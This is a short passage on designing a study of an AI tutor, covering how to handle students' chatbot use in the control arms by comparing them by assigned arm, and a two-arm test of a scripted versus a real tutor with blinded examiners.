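Many students in the waiting and lessons arms will use ChatGPT or another chatbot for homework, and the researchers can't realistically stop them. The researchers should record this use and still compare students by the arm they were assigned to. The tutor's lead over the waiting arm then estimates what it adds to whatever students already do, which is what someone deciding whether to pay for it needs to know. The company could test its own claim with only two arms, the scripted tutor and the unannounced real one, and examiners who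 don't know which tutor each student used.
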